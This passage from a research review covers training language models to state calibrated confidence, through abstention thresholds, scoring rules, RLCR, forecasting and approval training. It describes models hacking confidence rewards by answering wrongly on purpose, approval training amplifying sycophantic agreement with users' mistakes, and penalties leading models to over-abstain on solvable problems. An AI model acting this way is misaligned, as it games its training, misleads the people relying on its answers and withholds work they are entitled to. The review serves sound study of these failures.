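| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rate, which the check cut from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

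Stating the rubric accounts for only part of the improvement, because the check already helps in the second column, where errors lose a point but the penalty isn't stated in the prompt. With a stated penalty of zero, where the instructions forbid abstaining, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The small gains in the third column therefore don't show that abstaining on inconsistent answers leaves accuracy intact.

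The models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

### Following a stated threshold

More abstention doesn't always mean a model is applying the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 training snapshots of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

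Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Models can also be too cautious. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%.

Training on stated thresholds has had mixed results. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent gains from several changes to the reinforcement learning of a 14-billion-parameter model. A separately trained selector, which decided whether to release the model's answers, did better than a filter based on the model's own assessment. On questions from the dataset it was trained on, the selector released 31% of answers, compared with 20% for the filter,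 and 14.5% of the released answers were wrong, compared with 23%. On a second dataset, the selector still scored worse than always abstaining.

Learned abstention can also depend on details of the prompt. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain according to the stated threshold, and at a threshold of 75% it answered only 1% of questions. When Moon also asked it to reply in a few words, it answered more than 93%. Good behaviour under a rubric may therefore not carry over to ordinary conversations, where, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a threshold. A developer would still have to test the model on prompts without one.

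### What a threshold leaves out

In real use, some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit, and that overstating such a limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. A single stated penalty treats all errors alike, so it may not match the harm an error would do to a particular user. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves no room for useful replies in between. A model unsure of a birthday might truthfully say "sometime in autumn", or ask which person the user means.

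An abstention also shows only which side of the threshold the model's credence is on. If the medical assistant follows a 75% threshold, it names kidney disease whether its credence is 76% or 99%, and says "I don't know" whether its credence is 74% or 2%. A doctor who would order a test at a 10% risk needs to know whether the credence is 74% or 2%. Asking again at other thresholds would narrow the range, provided that the model follows them. An assistant that answers at 75% but abstains at 90% has a credence between those two values. Asking at every threshold would recover the credence itself, and a reward that averages over thresholds gives a model a reason to state that number directly.

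## Can language models be trained with scoring rules to state their confidence truthfully?

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward based only on whether the answer is right does not penalize confidence in a wrong answer. An overconfident model can stay that way or get worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with a correctness-only reward and tested it on a 2024 school competition. Its accuracy improved, but its average confidence also rose, and a measure of its overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

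Developers can instead ask the model for a confidence with every answer and use a scoring rule to set part of the reward. But because the model produces both the answer and the confidence, some rewards give it an incentive to answer wrongly.

### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. At a stated confidence of 80%, the reward is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 for a right answer and 0 − 0.64 = −0.64 for a wrong one.

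If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward follows from the earlier derivation of the Brier score:

$$p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best report is again q = p, which gives an expected score of p². Since p² grows with p, the most likely answer is also the best one to give. Suppose the medical assistant gives kidney disease a probability of 60% and some other diagnosis 30%. On average, naming kidney disease with 60% confidence scores 0.36, naming the other diagnosis with 30% confidence scores 0.09, and giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0.

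The logarithmic rule doesn't work here, although it is just as proper. If it replaces the Brier score, a truthful report earns an average of

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At p = 0.6, the first term adds 0.60 and the other two subtract about 0.67, so an honest attempt earns about −0.07 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with near-zero confidence, earns about 0. The model would therefore do better to give a wrong answer on purpose, even though its honest attempt is probably right. Tan and colleagues calculate that a deliberately wrong answer earns more whenever the honest attempt has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

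Damani and colleagues prove how large the bonus for a right answer has to be. When the stated confidence q is low, a right answer incurs a larger penalty than a wrong one, because it is further from what the model predicted. The bonus must be at least as large as the difference between the two penalties. Under the Brier score, that difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. Under the logarithmic rule, the difference grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough.

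They also built a small task to test whether a model would exploit this loophole. The prompt contained up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options, and the model had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed an invalid answer, −1, with a confidence of zero. Under the Brier version, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. Under the logarithmic version, it answered −1 almost every time, which gave it zero accuracy and a perfect calibration score.

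### How much RLCR improved calibration

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the needed paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information to answer. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training, which cover trivia, common sense, mathematics and graduate-level science. The table also includes a second network, a classifier trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

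| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The errors in the correctness-only row match what a model would get by always stating 100% confidence, since the model is wrong 37% of the time on HotpotQA and 46% of the time elsewhere. It did state more than 90% for nearly every HotpotQA answer. So its error on HotpotQA was lower than the base model's (0.37, down from 0.53) because its answers were better, not because it stated lower confidence.

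The RLCR model's confidence reports covered the whole range, with many between 40% and 80%, so it did not get its low calibration error by simply stating its average accuracy every time. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong HotpotQA answer, the right answer had the higher confidence 69% of the time, counting ties as half. For the correctness-only model, the figure was 50%, the same as chance.

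The gains are smaller on unfamiliar tasks. The RLCR model's calibration error there is 0.21, which is less than half the correctness-only model's error but seven times the RLCR model's error on HotpotQA. A doctor who used such a model on a new type of case could not take a stated confidence of 80% at face value.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar pattern. Accuracy was 72.9% under correctness-only training and 72.7% under RLCR, but calibration error was 0.26 under correctness-only training and 0.10 under RLCR. On unfamiliar tasks, the calibration errors were 0.49 and 0.25, respectively. Showing the model 500 examples of good uncertainty analysis beforehand reduced the two RLCR errors to 0.08 and 0.18, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a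 line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to analyse its doubts, but the prompt explains little of the improvement. The same instructions reduced the correctness-only model's error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was only 0.09 even when it had to state a confidence without writing an analysis.

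Results vary between models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an error of 0.38 under correctness-only training and 0.09 under RLCR, while Qwen3-8B had errors of 0.36 and 0.23. For each model, accuracy under the two rewards differed by less than one percentage point. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, however, reports that existing methods for improving calibration lowered accuracy in its experiments with Qwen3-8B. The proof that the calibration term does not reduce accuracy applies to the best possible policy, which training may not reach.

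### Which rewards invite deliberate errors

Tan and colleagues use the term "confidence reward hacking" for a model's answering wrongly or giving up because an error with low confidence earns more than an honest attempt. They work out which rewards give a model no reason to do this. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. As c rises, f must rise and g must fall in fixed proportion:

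$$f'(c) = (1-c)\,k(c), \qquad g'(c) = -c\,k(c), \qquad k(c) \ge 0$$

In addition, at a confidence near zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

The proportion makes the truthful report the best one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward changes with the stated confidence c at the rate p(1 − c)k(c) − (1 − p)ck(c), which simplifies to k(c)(p − c). This rate is never negative when c is below p and never positive when c is above p, so no report beats c = p. The condition at zero makes the most likely answer the best one to give. The expected reward for a truthful report changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). If this difference is not negative at p = 0, it never becomes negative, because f never decreases and g never increases.

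RLCR meets both conditions, with k = 2. The Brier score alone fails when the stated confidence is zero, because a right answer then scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0.

The same rewards arise from the abstention tests of the previous section, where a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). Suppose a model states a confidence of c. A grader can treat this as an answer on every test with a threshold below c and as an abstention on all the others, then average the scores with weights w(t):

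$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions has this form, apart from constants added to f and g. Weights of 2(1 − t) give RLCR, so low thresholds count more than high ones in RLCR. Equal weights give f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), a reward they call the Brier-log hybrid.

The weights also determine whether overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected reward more. For a model with a 70% chance of being right, reporting either 50% or 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.04 under RLCR. Under the hybrid, reporting 50% lowers it by 0.05 and reporting 90% lowers it by 0.13. A third scheme, "Overconfidence-4", penalizes understatement more, with reductions of 0.024 for 50% and 0.018 for 90%. The truthful 70% is the best report under all three, so the asymmetry would not affect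 a model that found the best report exactly. It can matter when a model's capacity is limited or training ends too early.

To test the theory, Tan and colleagues trained three small models (2 to 4 billion parameters) under a range of rewards. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed two source passages at random.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
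|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the weight on the Brier score means a model does better by answering wrong on purpose when its chance of being right is below 50%. For the logarithmic reward, the threshold is about 65%. Both rewards did proportionally the most damage on hard questions, and the logarithmic one did more damage overall, as the theory predicts. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

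Models do not always learn to hack a reward that allows it. Both rewards drove the same model's accuracy to almost zero on a set of advanced mathematics problems, but barely changed it on the original HotpotQA questions. Damani and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained their larger model on HotpotQA with the logarithmic reward, and it reached 59.5% accuracy. In Tan and colleagues' tests, reducing the weight on the logarithmic score to about a fifth also prevented hacking, because a deliberate error then increases the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%.

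A sound reward does not guarantee accurate answers. The Brier-log hybrid gives a model no reason to answer wrongly, but models trained with it got 33% of the easier advanced mathematics problems right, compared with 53% for models trained for correctness alone. Stated confidence mostly erred in the predicted direction. Models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident, and overconfidence generally shrank as the rewards penalised overstated confidence more heavily.

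### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

A developer can also prevent deliberate errors by excluding the answer from the training update. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) have the model answer first, then treat the answer as fixed and apply the reward only to the tokens that state its confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. They can therefore use the logarithmic rule without a bonus for correctness. They keep the corresponding probability slightly above 0 and slightly below 1 so that no penalty is infinite.

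On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this training reduced the calibration error of Llama-3-8B from 0.35 to 0.02 and left its accuracy at 63%. The improvement transferred unevenly to other subjects. The error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but stayed at about 0.29 on common-sense questions, although on both sets the model's stated confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

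Keeping the answer fixed may leave a model less well calibrated than training the answer and confidence together. Damani and colleagues took a model trained only for correctness and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may reinforce each other, or that a model already trained for correctness is a poor starting point.

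Reinforcement learning samples one confidence at a time and finds out how well it scored. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use supervised training, which can correct all the possible reports at once. The model writes an answer, and the method reads off the probability that the model gives to each number from 0 to 100 as its next token. If the answer's correctness is y (1 or 0) and the model gives probability r(i) to stating i%, the loss is

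$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} r(i)\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Suppose a model draws its stated confidence from the probabilities it assigns to a set of numbers. Its average Brier score over those draws is lowest in expectation when it puts all its probability on the number nearest to its chance of being right.

The results depended heavily on the model. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. RLCR reduced the error of a related Qwen2.5-7B model to 0.03, but its training and test conditions were different, so the methods can't be compared cleanly. Training on percentages also improved the models' use of "high", "medium" and "low", which suggests they learned more than which numbers to write.

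But a doctor may need more than a single answer with a single confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to several answers, each with its own confidence. In one example, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On a medical dataset, a model trained this way recovered more of the plausible diagnoses than three separate attempts by a single-answer RLCR model, and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

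### Forecasting real events

A model that forecasts a stated event outputs only a probability, so it has no separate answer to get wrong on purpose. The Brier score alone should therefore be enough to encourage truthful reports. But each event has only one outcome, which is a noisy guide to the quality of the forecast. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70% chance still receives a penalty of 0.49 three times in ten.

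In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, such as whether Apple would launch a phone on a given date. The model read earlier news headlines, stated a probability, and received the negative Brier score as its reward. It saw each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes would have let it memorise the outcomes.

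GRPO, the standard training algorithm, drove many forecasts to the extremes even though the reward was proper. It samples several forecasts for each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The division causes the problem. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model makes two forecasts, 70% and 90%. The 90% forecast scores 0.08 better if the event happens and 0.32 worse if it doesn't, so the truthful forecast scores better on average, by 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size. Training then favours the exaggerated forecast, because it scores better seven times in ten.

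When Turtel et al. trained a model with the standard algorithm, 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 8%. Damani et al. and Tan et al. also omit the division. A scoring rule is therefore proper in training only if the algorithm preserves the relative sizes of the rule's penalties.

The best version combined seven forecasts per question. It was better calibrated than its starting model and o1, a much larger OpenAI model, but it did not match the market.

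| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that outcome training can still push forecasts towards 0% or 100% if it runs long enough, and treats such forecasts as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. *OpenForecaster* describes a related problem with yes-or-no questions, where training reinforces wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which outcome rewards may in some set-ups lead a model to repeat base rates (how often such events usually happen).

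Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state a team's chance of winning at different points in American football games. Training on the actual results failed, partly because the updates corrupted the model's written reasoning. They then scored each forecast against a less noisy target, the share of past games won from similar situations, and kept the updates away from the reasoning. The model became as well calibrated as the betting market. It was also better calibrated than a leading model without special training, though that model and a simple statistical estimator matched its Brier score.

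The new target changes which report scores best. Suppose the model knows that a team's quarterback has just been injured and puts the team's chance of winning at 40%, while teams in similar situations have won 60% of the time. If the definition of "similar" ignores injuries, the model scores best by reporting 60%. The reward is proper for the historical win rate, but it can discourage the model from reporting what it knows about this game.

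Developers can also keep training a model as new events resolve. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained an agent on real outcomes with the negative Brier score for eight consecutive days, and the agent's forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, by applying proper scoring rules to real-world outcomes.

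### Is the trained number the model's own estimate?

These experiments compare reported confidence with outcomes, so they measure calibration directly but truthfulness only indirectly. Any number that tracks how often the answers are right will score well, whatever its source. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a separate classifier that did not produce the answers came close to RLCR's calibration on HotpotQA. Li and colleagues likewise used their method to assign confidences to answers from a different model, GPT-4o.

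Some results suggest that the reports draw on a fairly stable estimate. When Damani and colleagues kept an answer fixed and had the RLCR model analyse it repeatedly, the stated confidence usually changed little. Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue that the network already holds information about whether its answers are right, and that training teaches it to put that information into words. Their view fits the self-assessment that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma, but training could instead have created a new estimate that the model uses only when asked for its confidence.

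The RLCR model's reports also conflict with one another on unfamiliar tasks. When it gave different answers to the same question on different attempts, and only one could be right, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%. Those reports can't all match a single coherent set of credences, although separate runs of a model may have different credences.

A more direct test, borrowed from Smolin and Wilder, would check whether the confidence a model is trained to state predicts its other choices, such as which bets it accepts or when it asks for another test. If RLCR improved calibration without changing those choices, it would have taught the model only to fill in the confidence field better. Model size matters for this test because the experiments on confidence in answers mostly used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Smolin and Wilder found that a single number predicted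 weak models' choices poorly even before any training to report it.

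## How does training on human approval raise or lower stated confidence?

When no program can check an answer, developers can't apply a scoring rule, so they usually train on human approval instead. If the raters who compare a model's answers tend to choose the ones that sound confident, the reward model can learn that preference, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen it.

### A bonus for sounding sure

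Suppose a language model has credence p in its answer and states a confidence of q. Its reward is minus the Brier score, plus a bonus βq for sounding sure. By the earlier derivation of the Brier score, the expected reward is

$$-(q-p)^2 - p(1-p) + \beta q$$

This is highest where its slope, 2(p − q) + β, is zero, so the best report is p + β/2, up to a maximum of 1. With β = 0.2, a credence of 70% becomes a report of 80%, and any credence above 90% becomes a report of 100%. A listener who knew β could subtract 10 points from any lower report to recover the credence, but could not tell whether a report of 100% came from a credence of 91% or 99%. A negative β lowers reports. With β = −0.2, a credence of 70% becomes a report of 60%, and any credence below 10% becomes a report of zero.

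The example assumes that raters check every answer. If they check only a share c of the answers, and the Brier penalty applies only to those, the best report becomes p + β/(2c). With the same bonus and a quarter of the answers checked, reports rise by 0.4, so the best report is 100% for every credence above 60%. If raters check nothing, the best report is 100% at any credence. A mild preference for confidence can therefore inflate reports a great deal on subjects that raters know little about.

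### What raters and reward models prefer

Direct evidence about raters is limited. DeVilling asserts that they penalise admissions of uncertainty and often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate, hedged one, but the essay is a philosophical argument with no data on either tendency. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) infers a similar preference from reward models, which learn from raters' choices. It cites a study in which reward models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. These results seem to reflect a dislike of hedging more than a preference for emphasis.

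Raters who can't check the facts could have a sensible reason to prefer unhedged answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and their unhedged answers 40%. But once a reward model has learned this preference, a language model can raise its score by dropping the hedge, without making the answer any more likely to be right.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that reward models are biased towards high stated confidence. They added random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to answers from a standard test of reward models. When two copies of an answer differed only in the score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when the test marked that answer as the worse of a pair.

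Newer reward models still have the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader of a prominent ranking, on plain answers and on versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. Adding the hedge to the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

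Proper scoring rules reward high confidence in a right answer, so reward models can reasonably prefer plain right answers to hedged ones. The fault is in rewarding confidence in wrong answers too. Fein and colleagues also checked whether the reward models favoured a "high confidence" label more on questions where they could pick out the right answer. The correlation ranged from about zero to 0.35, so the better reward models do favour confidence somewhat more when it is justified.

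### Stated confidence before and after approval training

Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. Models trained only on example answers gave a broad range of ratings, while versions further trained on human preferences mostly gave ratings near 10.

The calibration results are less clear than this suggests. For Llama3-8B, calibration error fell after standard approval training in 9 of 12 comparisons. On the common-sense questions, when the model answered without written reasoning, the error fell from 0.21 to 0.17 and accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. If the whole calibration error was overconfidence, average stated confidence rose only from about 93% to 94%, because it was already so high that it had little room to rise.

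In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against one of the five reward models that score unhedged answers higher, and its average stated confidence stayed at 0.80. One possible reason is that this reward model had the highest correlation, 0.35, in the test of confidence labels. Another is that the starting model may have become overconfident during its earlier training to follow instructions.

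Token probabilities change much more. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models, which have had only pretraining, with their released versions on about 22,000 factual questions. Wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 were 10 to 35 times as common in the released versions. But training can affect the calibration of token probabilities and stated confidence differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites a 2023 finding that approval training made token probabilities less calibrated and stated numbers more calibrated.

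The evidence that reward models favour confidence is stronger than the evidence that training with them raises the probabilities a model states. The effect on ordinary wording may be larger, because few users ask for a number and a model can leave out its doubts. *Wrong with Confidence* found that 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. When a question omitted information needed to answer it, only 6% of the attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. The study did not compare models before and after approval training, so its results don't establish how much of this the training caused.

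### When training amplifies agreement

Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user, and this can push stated confidence either way. Replace the bonus for sounding sure with a penalty γ(q − u)², where u is the probability that the user seems to hold. The best report is then

$$\frac{p+\gamma u}{1+\gamma}$$

Suppose γ = 0.5 and the medical assistant's credence in kidney disease is 60%. It reports a probability of 70% to a doctor who seems 90% sure, and 50% to one who seems 30% sure.

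Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes agreement with false beliefs more common. Approval training usually maximises reward while penalising drift from the starting model. In the ideal case, it multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward r, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

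$$\text{new probability} \;\propto\; \text{old probability} \times e^{kr}$$

Training makes agreement on a given prompt more common exactly when the average of e^{kr} is higher among responses that agree with the user than among responses that correct the user. Here r is a response's reward, and k measures how strongly training favours high-reward responses.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing always scores one point more than correcting. If k is how strongly training favors higher scores, training with k = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 40%, and k = 3 raises it to 83%. A model that never agreed before training would not change.

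Weak training favors whichever kind of response, agreement or correction, has the higher average reward. Stronger training can favor the other kind if a few of its responses score very high. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth, perhaps an especially charming one, scores 5. Agreement averages only 0.5, so weak training slightly reduces it. But if the model starts out agreeing half the time, training with k = 1 raises that to 85%, and nearly all of those agreeing responses are the charming kind.

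Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, they consider the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, it gives agreeing responses a higher average reward when the average of these log-odds is positive. Corrections can therefore get the higher average reward even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an agreeing response to each of nine corrections, but only 1% prefer it to a tenth. The average log-odds is then −0.28, so corrections get the higher average reward.

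The researchers tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then drew several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of draws grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and less common on the others, as expected from the theory. A model with full approval training also agreed with users' mistakes more often than its predecessor.

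So on most of these prompts, correcting the user earned a higher reward. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may believe the mistaken claim.

### Where in training sycophancy appears

Approval training may not be where sycophancy starts. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 snapshots from five families of open models, from base model to release. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". They measured the lead, which is the log-odds of the model's own answer against the suggested one, and the push, which is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large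 as the lead.

A confident model can look like an independent one if we don't separate its lead from the weight it gives a suggestion. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%. Its lead, the natural log of the ratio of these probabilities, is 1.1, so a suggestion that reduces the lead by 2 changes its answer. If later training changes the probabilities to 98% and 1%, the lead is 4.6, and the same reduction no longer changes the answer. In these experiments, training after the base stage multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, while accuracy changed much less.

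Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger known for being wrong. But when the user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept those with the largest lead over the alternatives. Released models dropped more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

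Human preferences also explain only part of this habit. In the Tülu-3 family, the habit was strongest after training on example answers, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo-2 family, it grew at every stage of training. The experiments used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether training a model to agree harms its calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the model's calibration error was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after. Despite the paper's title, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

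This null result doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless to stated confidence. Sahoo measured the probabilities of the answer letters, not the model's stated confidence. The training may also have been too weak, since the original model tended to resist the planted answer and corrected it in two of three sampled prompts.

### When stated confidence is too low

Raters who have suffered from confident mistakes might punish them heavily, which would push reports down. Suppose a grader uses the Brier score but multiplies the penalty by m whenever the answer is wrong. The best report is then

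$$\frac{p}{p+m(1-p)}$$

If errors count triple, a model with a credence of 80% does best by reporting 57%, and a model with a credence of 50% does best by reporting 25%.

Experiments with penalties for errors produce excess caution, although they mostly measure abstention. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models on logic puzzles with various penalties for wrong answers. Higher penalties turned errors into abstentions, but also led models to give up on some puzzles they could have solved. Phrases such as "This is too complex for me" appeared only in models trained with a penalty. The small medical model described earlier, which learned to abstain on every question, is a more extreme case. In both experiments, the reward came from checking answers, not from human approval.

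Merely telling a model about a penalty doesn't seem to change its stated confidence much. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the average stayed almost the same however large a penalty the prompt described.

Rewarding models for hedging can make them hedge too much. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained models to write a special marker when they were unsure, and some of the rewards led them to overuse it. But a model that mostly reports low confidence may still be well calibrated. In the same study, a Qwen model trained with a Brier-based reward reported mostly low confidence and had a very low calibration error, which means that most of its answers were wrong.

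The best evidence of confidence that is too low comes from conversations in which someone disagrees. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was. Suppose Gemma gives its answer 80%, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the probability should fall to

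$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, which in this example would take it to about 37%. Supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far as it should.

These figures are from prompts that hid Gemma's first answer. Showing Gemma that answer, with no new evidence, raised its confidence by about 0.2. Gemma can thus be overconfident in an answer it has just given, but too quick to doubt an answer when someone else disputes it.

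Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from token probabilities and did not compare stages of training, so their experiment can't show that approval training caused the overreaction. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly keep their answers after an objection that gives no reason, which suggests that models learn some of the overreaction after pretraining. When a doctor asks "are you sure?" about a diagnosis, the question may lower the assistant's confidence without giving it any reason to think the diagnosis less likely.

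### Remedies and their costs

Leng and colleagues tried two ways of removing the bias during approval training. The first retrains the reward model on answers with confidence scores attached, so that it prefers high scores on the answers people chose and low scores on the ones they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward. If r is the answer's score without its confidence statement, r̄ the running average of such scores and s the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the new reward is

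$$r + 2\,(r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

A model now gains from stating high confidence when its answer scores above average and loses from it when the answer scores below average. The table shows Llama3-8B's results on the common-sense questions and on two tests of general helpfulness, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. "Separation" is the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half.

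| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
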